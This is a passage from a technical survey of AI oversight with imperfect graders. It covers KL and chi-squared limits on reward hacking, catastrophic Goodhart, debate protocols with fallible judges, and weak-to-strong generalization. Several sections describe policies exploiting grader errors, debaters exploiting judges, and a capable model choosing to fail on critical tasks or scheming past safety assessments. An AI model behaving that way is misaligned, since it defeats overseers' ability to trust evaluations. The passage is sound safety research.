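Selection at every step of an answer needs a much stricter limit than selection among finished answers, because density ratios multiply across steps. If selection with a grader of partial answers makes each of 100 steps up to 1.1 times as likely, the whole answer can become almost 14,000 times as likely. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that standard methods can fail completely because they amplify apparently harmless errors in such graders.

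### Why a KL penalty gives weak protection

Developers usually limit training with the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained policy's outputs. Suppose training moves all of the policy's probability onto E without changing the relative frequency of the outputs within E. Every density ratio there is then 1/ε, so the KL divergence is only

ln(1/ε) = ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats

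where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. The logarithm makes even very rare errors cheap to reach, as a comparison with χ² shows:

| Errors before training | Errors after training | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 2.8 | 249 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 6.9 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 13.8 | 999,999 |

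For an answer of 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), 6.9 nats is 0.014 nats per token. A useful change of style that adds 0.05 nats of KL divergence per token would add 25 nats in total. A KL limit that allows this change would also allow the policy to produce only errors.

A KL penalty can still give a guarantee if it is strong and the scores are bounded. The policy that maximises grader reward g minus β times the KL divergence from π₀ gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y)e^(g(y)/β). If scores lie between 0 and 1, no output can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under π₀, so the error rate is at most εe^(1/β). For ε = 0.1%, this bound is 0.27% when β = 1 and 15% when β = 0.2. When β = 0.1, it exceeds 100% and so gives no guarantee.

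As in the replicator equation, errors become more common relative to correct answers at this optimum only if they score higher, but a small advantage can greatly increase their share. Suppose β = 0.01, as in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, and before training one output in a thousand contains a trigger and scores 0.07 more than the rest. Outputs with the trigger would then make up just over half of the total at the optimum.

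### When scores have no upper limit

A KL penalty can fail completely when the grader's scores have no fixed maximum, as is the case for many reward models. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the grader reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the probability of a value above x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx). They prove that if the base policy's grader rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, and the score depends only on the finished text, then some policies achieve an average grader reward as high as desired with a KL divergence from the base policy as close to zero as desired.

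Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³ for large x, so one output in a trillion scores above 10,000. If a policy raises the share of such outputs to 0.1%, they add at least 10 to its average score, while the other 99.9% of its outputs are no better than before. The KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, because the policy still rarely produces the high-scoring outputs. If the probability of a score above x were e^(−x) instead, raising the share of outputs that score above 10,000 to 0.1% would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

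When the large scores come from errors and the true reward has light tails, such a policy gains almost no true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. But systematic errors can easily violate independence. In one of their examples, a grader is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the outputs with the highest scores are no better than average, because the noise on middling outputs produces most of the extreme scores.

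Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models for heavy tails, mainly using random text and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the reward models would score unusually highly. The best text scored about 2.2, compared with a base average of 0.3, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it for 1% of outputs would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model and gain only about 0.02 in average score. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out exploits that need less divergence.

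Light tails alone don't explain why training against reward models often works, since earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that too much optimisation lowers true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on the true reward. An answer checker that scores 0 or 1 can't have heavy tails, but capping scores can create other errors. For instance, a trading agent whose rewards are capped in both directions has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both reach the lower limit.

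### Why a low average error isn't enough

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on test examples. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask how low this error must be to guarantee that the best policy under the learned reward has low true regret. If every possible output has some probability in the data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees this. But the error threshold is proportional to the probability of the rarest output. For a one-step task with a million equally likely outputs, their bound guarantees regret below 10% of its maximum only if the average error is below about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the reward range. This bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

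More data of the right kind may not solve the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 bad policies that have no outputs in common. In any dataset, the outputs of at least one of these policies must make up 0.1% of the examples or less. A reward model could give those outputs the highest scores while keeping its average error within 0.1% of the reward range. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that can answer a harmful request in many styles, such as one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. At least one such style will probably be very rare in the training data.

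A similar result holds for training with a KL penalty, provided that every question has a bad answer that the base policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Under the formula for the best penalised policy, an answer with base probability p needs a score advantage of about β ln(1/p) to dominate the policy's output, but an error of that size adds only pβ ln(1/p) to the grader's average error under the base policy. With β = 0.2 and p = one in a million, the advantage is 2.8 and its contribution to the average error is 0.0000028. A grader with scores between 0 and 1 could not give an advantage that large.

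These are worst-case results. Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution unsafe if even one reward model with low average error would lead to a bad policy. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce such a reward model.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar outputs

A more cautious method penalizes the policy for moving away from outputs where the grader is known to be accurate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, do this with a penalty on χ² instead of KL. Let s² be the grader's mean squared error on the base policy's outputs. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the grader's average error on another policy's outputs is at most s√(1 + χ²). A χ² penalty therefore sacrifices some grader reward to limit the effect of the grader's errors. This principle is called pessimism.

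The best policy under this penalty has probabilities

π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (g(y) − λ)/β)

where λ is chosen so that they add up to one. (This formula uses half the χ² divergence defined above as the penalty.) The density ratio rises in a straight line with the score, not exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it can't exceed 11, whereas the limit under a KL penalty with the same β is e^10, or about 22,000.

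Huang, Block and colleagues measure regret against a chosen comparator policy. Their coverage coefficient, C, is the average under the base policy of the squared ratio of the comparator's density to the base policy's. C is low when the base policy already produces the comparator's outputs fairly often. With the right β and enough samples, their method has regret of order s√C. No method that uses only samples from the base policy, their probabilities and their grader scores can guarantee a better rate.

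For best-of-N, leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on regret is

C/N + s√N

A larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, so the first term falls with N, but it is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one, so the second term rises. Even with the best N, the bound falls only in proportion to s^(2/3), where s is the grader's typical error. Reducing s tenfold would cut this bound by a factor of 4.6, compared with 10 for the pessimistic method. Best-of-N does nearly as well as the pessimistic method when the comparator's largest density ratio, not just its average, is small.

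They tested both methods by selecting among samples from existing models, without training them. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 samples per question:

| Test | Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | Gemma-RM | +7.6% | +14.3% |
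| MATH | Llama-RM | +41.7% | +41.5% |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model on GSM8K and made little difference with better ones. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang, Block and colleagues reported its results at the best β but used a fixed, very large N for best-of-N instead of choosing the best N. They explain that their theory predicts little difference when answers are either right or wrong, as they were here, and that the methods might differ more when answers are graded by degree, such as on the quality of a proof.

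Using several reward models and taking the lowest score is another form of pessimism. If three models score an output 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the output gets 0.2, so the policy gains little reward by producing it. But if all three wrongly give it 0.9, it still gets 0.9. An ensemble is therefore pessimistic only where its members disagree, and panels of graders often share errors. In the bound Mε, taking the minimum reduces ε to the share of outputs that every member overrates. Moya and colleagues cite a study that found, according to its title, that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Taking the minimum can also reject more correct answers. If three graders each independently reject 20% of correct answers, the minimum rejects 49% of them.

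Moya and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues. According to its title, regularising the gradient mitigates reward hacking. This approach constrains how training proceeds, but a reduction in reward hacking doesn't by itself show that the density ratio is bounded.

### When the base policy is itself an imitation

The base policy is usually a network that has learned to imitate human text, so a trained policy can stay close to it without staying close to what people would do. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the base policy gives it a probability of 0.5%. A trained policy that matches the base policy exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the base policy but an infinite one from the person.

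Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this problem can persist even with a very careful imitator and a lot of data. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the person acts, gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs, and updates by Bayes' rule. One such hypothesis is that the person will act normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximises the grader reward. Past data can't make this hypothesis less likely relative to the hypothesis that the person always acts normally, because both make the same predictions until the event occurs.

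If the event and the reward function are simple to describe, the unusual hypothesis is only slightly longer than the ordinary one, so it keeps a noticeable share of the weight. A policy can then switch to near-optimal behaviour once the event occurs, with only a small total KL divergence. The theorem's upper bound on this divergence depends on the length of the necessary programs, not on how long the policy behaves this way. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

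To look for a similar effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in conversation with a student played by Mixtral, a language model. Another model rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies and gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The policy had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from Mixtral's own behaviour over a 256-token conversation.

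With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies so that the student would too. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once a few empty replies had appeared, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained teacher better in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 84.7% with the 10-nat policy. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations, even though the same budget allowed less KL divergence per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

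The experiment had only a few runs, and it doesn't directly confirm the theorem, which concerns an idealised imitator that nobody can compute. Silence was a simple strategy, but it arose for reasons other than being simple to describe as reward-maximising. The results do show how a policy can incur the penalty once for a change that affects everything after it.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic base policy, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the person. If one of those models is accurate, an action the person would never take gets probability zero, and a KL limit relative to this base policy is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. When the probabilities add up to less than one, the policy asks for help with the remaining probability. There is no known practical way to build this policy for language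 models. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

The bounds Mε and √(ε(1 + χ²)) still hold for an ordinary model trained to imitate human text. But the developer must measure ε on the model's own outputs, because the human text may contain fewer of the errors.

### The cost in performance

A limit on how much training can amplify errors also limits how much it can amplify correct answers. If the base policy is right a fraction R₀ of the time, a policy with density ratios of at most M is right at most MR₀ of the time. Reaching 90% accuracy therefore requires M to be at least 0.9/R₀, and the guarantee on errors weakens accordingly:

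| Base accuracy | Smallest M that allows 90% accuracy | Bound on the error rate (ε = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.18% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 0.45% |
| 1% | 90 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 90% |

Limiting how far training moves the model works well when the model already produces good answers fairly often and needs to do so more reliably. It gives little protection when training is meant to find solutions that the base policy almost never produces, because the grader may be unable to distinguish a rare success from a rare error. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise finds that how far a sampling method falls short depends on both the grader's accuracy and how well the base policy covers good answers.

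Real graders often have error rates well above 0.1%. If a base policy is right 20% of the time and the grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, as AceMath-7B-RM did in one test, false positives make up 1.6% of the base policy's outputs. With M = 4.5, they make up at most 7.2% of outputs after training. For graders that accept a third of wrong answers, the bound gives no useful guarantee at any M that allows much improvement.

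A developer can move the model further by training in stages, using each trained policy as the base policy for the next stage. Three stages with M = 10 allow a thousandfold change in total. But the share of errors can grow tenfold at each stage, so the developer needs new trusted labels before each one to check that ε is still small.

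## Debate with a bounded share of wrong judgments

The bounds on a trained policy hold for any pattern of grader errors, provided that errors are rare among the base policy's outputs. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025, UK AI Security Institute) similarly assumes that the judge in a debate between two models is wrong on a small share of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. He proposes a protocol that guards against the errors falling on the worst possible questions.

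### From a large claim to a small question

Irving and two colleagues introduced debate as a training method in 2018. One model, Alice, defends a claim, and another, Bob, challenges it. The judge is a person, or a model trained to predict people's judgments, and may be unable to assess the whole claim. Alice therefore breaks it into smaller claims, and Bob picks one to dispute. They repeat this until they reach a question the judge can answer directly, and that answer decides who wins the reward.

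If every claim has 99 parts and the debate goes three levels deep, a full check would take 970,299 judgments, but the debate needs only one. If Alice's claim is false, at least one of its parts must be false, and Bob tries to lead the judge to it.

Debaters who can choose the question may pick one that the judge gets wrong. If the judge errs on one question in a thousand, choosing at random would spoil one debate in a thousand, but choosing deliberately could spoil nearly all of them. Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that the full set of judgments would give a safe answer despite the judge's errors, which Irving considers a strong assumption. Asking more questions can average out random errors, but avoiding systematic errors requires asking different questions.

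### Letting the challenger overwrite answers

Let μ be a probability distribution over questions. Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ. Bob may then choose any set of questions whose total probability under μ is at most ε. If the debate reaches a question in the set, Bob's answer replaces the judge's. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that works whichever set Bob chooses.

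False claims lose because Bob can choose the set of questions that the judge actually gets wrong. If the assumption holds, this set is small enough for him to choose. Bob replaces each wrong answer with the right one, and the debate proceeds as if the judge were perfect.

However, some true claims also lose. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. One of Alice's claims depends on a single question. Each of her other claims is that most of 99 studies support some conclusion. The judge decides whether each study supports it, and Alice needs at least 50 judgments in her favor.

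| Alice's claim | Studies or questions that really support it | Support according to the judge | Support after Bob overwrites ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, rests on one question | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True, narrow majority | 55 of 99 | 55 | 45 |
| False, judge wrongly accepts ten studies | 45 of 99 | 55 | 45 |
| True, judge wrongly rejects ten studies | 99 of 99 | 89 | 79 |

Alice would win all four debates without Bob's power to overwrite, but with it she wins only the last. The second and third claims get the same support from the judge, so a protocol that has access only to the judge's answers may have no way to accept one and reject the other. The last claim has to hold up despite both the judge's errors and Bob's changes, which total 2ε.

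A loss for Alice therefore doesn't show that her claim is false. In a comment on the 2025 research agenda of UK AISI's Alignment Team, Irving suggests that the protocol should report uncertainty whenever changing an ε-fraction of answers could reverse the result.

Requiring that a claim not depend on any one answer means rejecting some true claims. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) defend a similar requirement in *How to Avoid Debate*. They argue that people make mistakes, so a result that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people. As with panels of graders, this helps only with errors that aren't shared.

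Many useful arguments also can't avoid a single weak point. UK AISI gives the example of a debate that begins by spelling out what the question means. If that step is wrong, so is everything after it. The institute hopes to prove that arguments need less protection against accidental mistakes than against deliberate ones, but this is still an open problem.

### Natural questions and debaters' questions

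The protocol also needs a choice of μ, for which Irving considers two distributions. The natural distribution might contain the questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution contains the questions that reach the judge after the debaters have learned to play well.

The questions that trained debaters ask may have little in common with natural questions. Suppose the judge is wrong on 0.1% of natural questions, and the debaters ask only strange questions of a kind that makes up 0.1% of natural questions. The judge could then be wrong every time. This is the same shift that density-ratio bounds are meant to limit.

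If the protocol measures Bob's set on the natural distribution, Bob can overwrite the answer to every strange question, so true claims lose as well as false ones. If it uses the induced distribution, Bob can correct the answers to only one in a thousand of the strange questions, but the judge may be wrong on all of them, so its good record on natural questions gives no protection.

A developer can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters. Training changes this distribution, so the developer has to keep remeasuring the judge's error rate, as with any grader.

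### The halting-problem objection

The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that Bob's freedom might make it impossible for Alice to win on hard questions. His example uses Turing machines, which are mathematical models of computer programs. No general procedure can determine, for every machine, whether it will eventually halt. Suppose the judge knows the answer for every machine, and the debate is about whether machine T halts. If μ weights all machines equally, the answers relevant to T are a tiny share of the total, so Bob can overwrite them all. Alice can then win only if she can prove the answer without the judge.

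The same problem arises outside Turing machines. With a million equally likely questions and ε = 0.1%, Bob could overwrite 1,000 answers, which is more than many debates would use. The earlier claim with 99 supporting studies survived only because there were just 10,000 questions in total. Supporting a claim with many separate questions helps only if those questions have enough weight under μ.

Irving's reply to Wei Dai didn't address this analogy. One possible response is to make Bob choose his set before he sees the claim. In theory, this wouldn't weaken an honest Bob, because the judge's errors are the same whatever the claim. A dishonest Bob could no longer use his whole allowance against one argument. But Bob would need to know the judge's weaknesses on every subject in advance.

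Another response is to measure errors within each argument. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the answers it uses change. They show that a verifier can check such a computation by examining roughly 1/ε answers, even without an opposing model. Alice's claim with 99 supporting studies would be robust at ε = 10%, however many other questions existed. But to rely on this, a developer must assume that the judge is wrong on at most 10% of the questions in each argument. An error rate of 0.1% over all questions doesn't guarantee this, because the errors could all fall in one argument.

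### When the debaters have limited abilities

A set of questions is too large for Bob to write down, since listing it would take a yes or no for every possible question. Irving instead stores the set as a model. At the start of the debate, the program saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and anyone can ask Cliff whether a question is in the set. The program restores the saved copy before each question, so Cliff's answers can't depend on how the debate is going. Before Alice and Bob begin, the program draws questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't put too many of them in the set.

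This check takes fairly little work because the judge doesn't have to answer any of the questions drawn. It takes about 20,000 draws to distinguish reliably between a Cliff that covers 0.1% of questions and one that covers 0.2%.

A Cliff that can choose which questions to claim is much harder to create, because it has to account for problems that may arise deep in the debate. Irving considers building Cliff gradually as the debate proceeds, but the same questions can come up in different branches of an argument, so the program can't simply divide the allowance among the branches.

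Debaters with limited abilities also can't use a set unless they can describe it efficiently. For example, if the judge believes any argument with an impressive citation, Bob can easily describe the errors and correct them. But if the errors have no common feature that Bob can recognise, he can't correct them, even if there are very few, so the proof that false claims lose no longer applies. Irving suspects some guarantee is still possible but isn't confident.

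### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

Debaters with limited computing power face another problem, even with a perfect judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which Alice breaks a false claim into parts so that only one is wrong, and neither she nor Bob can feasibly find the wrong part. The prover-estimator protocol avoids this problem for claims with sufficiently stable arguments, meaning that small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion.

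*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can either dispute one part of Alice's argument or win immediately by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, but fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must not support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If she says that 50 of the 99 support it, she may be wrong about as few as one, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol can therefore require Alice to use arguments like the first.

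If this happens at each of three levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false answer is about 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times would catch Alice about 99% of the time, while a full check would take 970,299 judgments. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats the judge as a black box can find a flaw with substantially fewer queries.

The theorems don't directly protect against a faulty judge, because they define the correct result by the human judgments. But the limit on sensitivity leaves some room for error. For a false claim to appear to have the support of 66 papers, the judge must wrongly accept at least 17 of the 99. Over three levels, the judge must err on at least 17³ of the 99³ final questions, or about 0.5%. Alice can weaken this protection, because she chooses how to break down her claim and can favour questions on which the judge makes many mistakes.

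### How often judges are wrong

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε, since many important questions have no known answer to compare with the judge's. Irving suggested putting more effort into some questions, for example by giving teams of experts more time, and comparing the resulting answers with the judge's. He also suggested raising ε until the protocol stops being useful for the intended task, then lowering it slightly.

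The first approach can find many errors, but it misses any that the experts share with the judge. The second shows how much error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but not how much the judge makes. Irving acknowledges that this isn't ideal.

Experiments suggest that judges' errors are often systematic. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) showed 106 people GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. On average, their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right.

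Participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% when GPT-4 also suggested what to investigate. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer. When they found no evidence against an answer, many took that as confirmation that it was right. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, not debates with several turns.

The way debaters present their arguments can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In some debates, one side used unnecessary jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to anchor the judge's opinion. These tactics moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. This result may overstate the tactics' usual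 effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one language model.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so the two in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier.

Debate can help despite these biases. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing from a single adviser did not improve it. Results for language-model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could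 be due to chance.

None of these error rates is an estimate of ε. Participants judged whole disputes, whereas ε concerns the small questions at the end of a debate, which should be easier. The debaters also hadn't been trained against these judges. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They also report the finding in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

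Bob's power to overwrite answers is most useful when the judge tends to accept false claims. This tendency seems common. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), false positives made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 settings.

Developers can deal with known biases more directly. For example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* instructs its judge to reject a mathematical solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it, because the debater might have invented the result. Irving's protocol is meant for the errors that remain after such precautions.

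### Failures that a model can choose

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, training may produce debaters that are honest and correct on only a share 1 − ε of questions, where ε is the debaters' failure rate. UK AISI points out that learning theory usually treats such failures as random draws from the data distribution, but a sufficiently capable model might choose where to fail.

Suppose a model performs a million tasks with a failure rate of 0.1%, and 100 of the tasks are critical. If its 1,000 failures are spread randomly across the tasks, the expected number of critical failures is 0.1. If the model chooses when to fail, it can fail on all 100 critical tasks and still have the same failure rate.

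The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average across questions. The protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues is stronger in this respect, because its guarantee applies to each question separately. But Bob must still follow the right strategy on that question, and a guarantee about the rules doesn't show that he has learned to do so in training.

Continuing to train a model on the tasks it encounters in use doesn't remove the problem either. AISI's *Learning Theory* research agenda notes that such training bounds only average regret, so individual errors can still occur. It leaves open whether developers could limit what a system can do when it fails, or check proposed actions before the system carries them out. The Alignment Team's agenda also suggests averaging many outputs so that no single one is decisive. This could reduce the effect of occasional failures, but not consistent ones.

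Errors can become harder to catch even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that research the safety of their successors. Training on human approval teaches the agents to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that reviewers miss.

For example, suppose an agent makes 90 plain errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the plain errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 82 of the 100. If training removes exactly the errors they catch, 9 of each kind remain, and reviewers now catch only half. After another round, about 9 errors remain, and reviewers catch 18% of them. The agent makes far fewer errors than it did at the start, but an early measurement of how often reviewers miss an error would be badly out of date.

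Bowkis and colleagues also warn that a safety assessment can be wrong even if every piece of evidence is sound. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, the papers' agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears, as with a panel of graders that has few effective votes.

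The mistake can be large. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the model is scheming and a 90% chance that the theory is right. Each paper always clears a model that isn't scheming. It also clears a scheming model half the time if the theory is right, and every time if the theory is wrong. After ten favourable papers, the chance of scheming is about 9%. Treating the papers as independent would give 0.25%.

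Bob's power to overwrite answers doesn't fix this, because the judge may correctly assess what each paper found and the debate may still combine the findings wrongly. Bob then has no wrong answers to correct. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing debate protocols can't yet combine uncertain, correlated evidence properly. Having an agent select a few key papers would simplify the task, but people would then have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues instead propose that agents periodically condense a body of research into a few new studies, and that a separate agent test whether those studies are enough to predict the original conclusions.

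## Students that correct their teacher's errors

Debate is meant to get better judgments from a fallible judge. A developer can also accept the judgments as they are and change how the model uses them. In this approach, a student model learns to imitate labels or example answers from a teacher, which may be less capable than the student, rather than searching for outputs with high scores. The student sometimes becomes more accurate than its teacher, even when the teacher's errors are systematic.

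### Random labels and biased labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Of every 101 labels on images of a given digit, about 11 were correct, and each of the nine wrong digits appeared about 10 times. The best network still recognised 91% of new digits.

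A student can learn the right answer when it is only slightly more common among the labels than any single wrong one. When the wrong labels favoured particular digits, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with enough data, some networks can tolerate random errors in up to 90% of labels when there are ten classes. Noisier labels require a larger dataset. To reach 90% accuracy, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten noisy ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty.

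In these experiments, the chance of a wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular image, so the results don't show that a modest bias in a grader's labels would do little harm. If a labeller always calls a 7 with a crossbar a 1, those images never get the right label. The student then fits the labels best by learning the bias, as with the grader that mislabels every example containing a keyword.

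*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested whether language models can correct their teacher's errors. A strong model trained on a weak model's labels often outperformed the weak model. The paper then compared sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error. When the errors were random, the student often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, the student soon learned to reproduce them. With a real weak model's errors, the student often improved at first and then began to copy its teacher.

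In another test, every prompt included the teacher's label, which made the teacher easy to imitate. The student then closed only 0.2% of the gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% in the original tasks. Students may therefore correct their teachers' errors partly because they are bad at predicting their teachers' labels, so more capable students could correct fewer errors.

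### How correct neighbours expose a wrong label

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can correct errors that aren't random. The teacher always gives the same text the same label, and it can leave texts unlabeled. In one example, it labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

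The theory covers two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the teacher on texts that the teacher labelled. In coverage expansion, the student does well on texts that the teacher skipped. Both depend on which texts the student treats as similar. Consider these negative reviews, which are close enough in meaning to count as neighbours:

| Review | Teacher's label |
|---|---|
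| An incredible waste of two hours | Positive (wrong) |
| A horrible waste of two hours | Negative |
| Two horrible hours, all wasted | Negative |
| Horrible, and it wasted my evening | Negative |
| Two hours wasted | None |

A student that gives neighbours the same label disagrees with three of the teacher's labels if it calls them all positive, but with only one if it calls them all negative, so fitting the labels as well as possible corrects the mistake. The student also gets the unlabelled review right. But a student that only counts words can match every label by relying on "incredible" and "horrible", and it would learn nothing about the unlabelled review.

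The expansion condition extends this idea to large sets of texts. It is defined on all the reviews of one true class, such as negative, that the teacher labelled. The condition holds with strength c if the neighbours of any sufficiently large set containing a share s of the correctly labelled reviews include more than a share c × s of the wrongly labelled ones. It only has to hold for sets where some possible student labels every review correctly and gives each review's neighbours the same label as the review. That student is then also right about the neighbours that the teacher labelled wrongly.

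Let α be the teacher's error rate on the class, and call a text unstable if the student gives any of its neighbours a different label. If the student disagrees with the teacher on few enough texts and few are unstable, then

**student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α(1 − 1.5c) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × unstable share**

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of texts, the student disagrees with it on 10%, and no text is unstable. The student's error is then at most 6.5% if c = 0.9 and at most 20% if c = 0. The 20% bound is just the sum of the teacher's error and the disagreement. When a stable student disagrees with its teacher as often as the teacher errs, the bound guarantees an improvement over the teacher only if c is above two-thirds.

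The condition fails when an error covers whole neighbourhoods. If the teacher labels every sarcastic review positive, and the neighbours of sarcastic reviews are also sarcastic, then no correctly labelled neighbour contradicts the error. The student can copy the error and still give similar texts the same label. A judge that accepts every confident answer may create the same problem.

Keywords pose a different difficulty. If a grader accepts wrong answers that contain "python", removing the word from one produces a neighbour that it grades correctly. But a language model can easily detect the word, so it need not treat the two answers alike.

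Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with the "incredible" and "horrible" rule as the teacher. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each review. The table gives the student's worst error in five runs on reviews that the teacher had labelled:

| True class | Measured c | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
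| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected the teacher's errors on negative reviews but not on positive ones, as the bounds suggested. On reviews that the teacher had skipped, the student's error rates were 16% and 29%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers measured c with a heuristic that can miss the worst sets, so these bounds are estimates. They also needed the true labels to know which reviews the teacher had got wrong, so a developer who has only the teacher's labels can't make this check.

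### Which errors the student inherits

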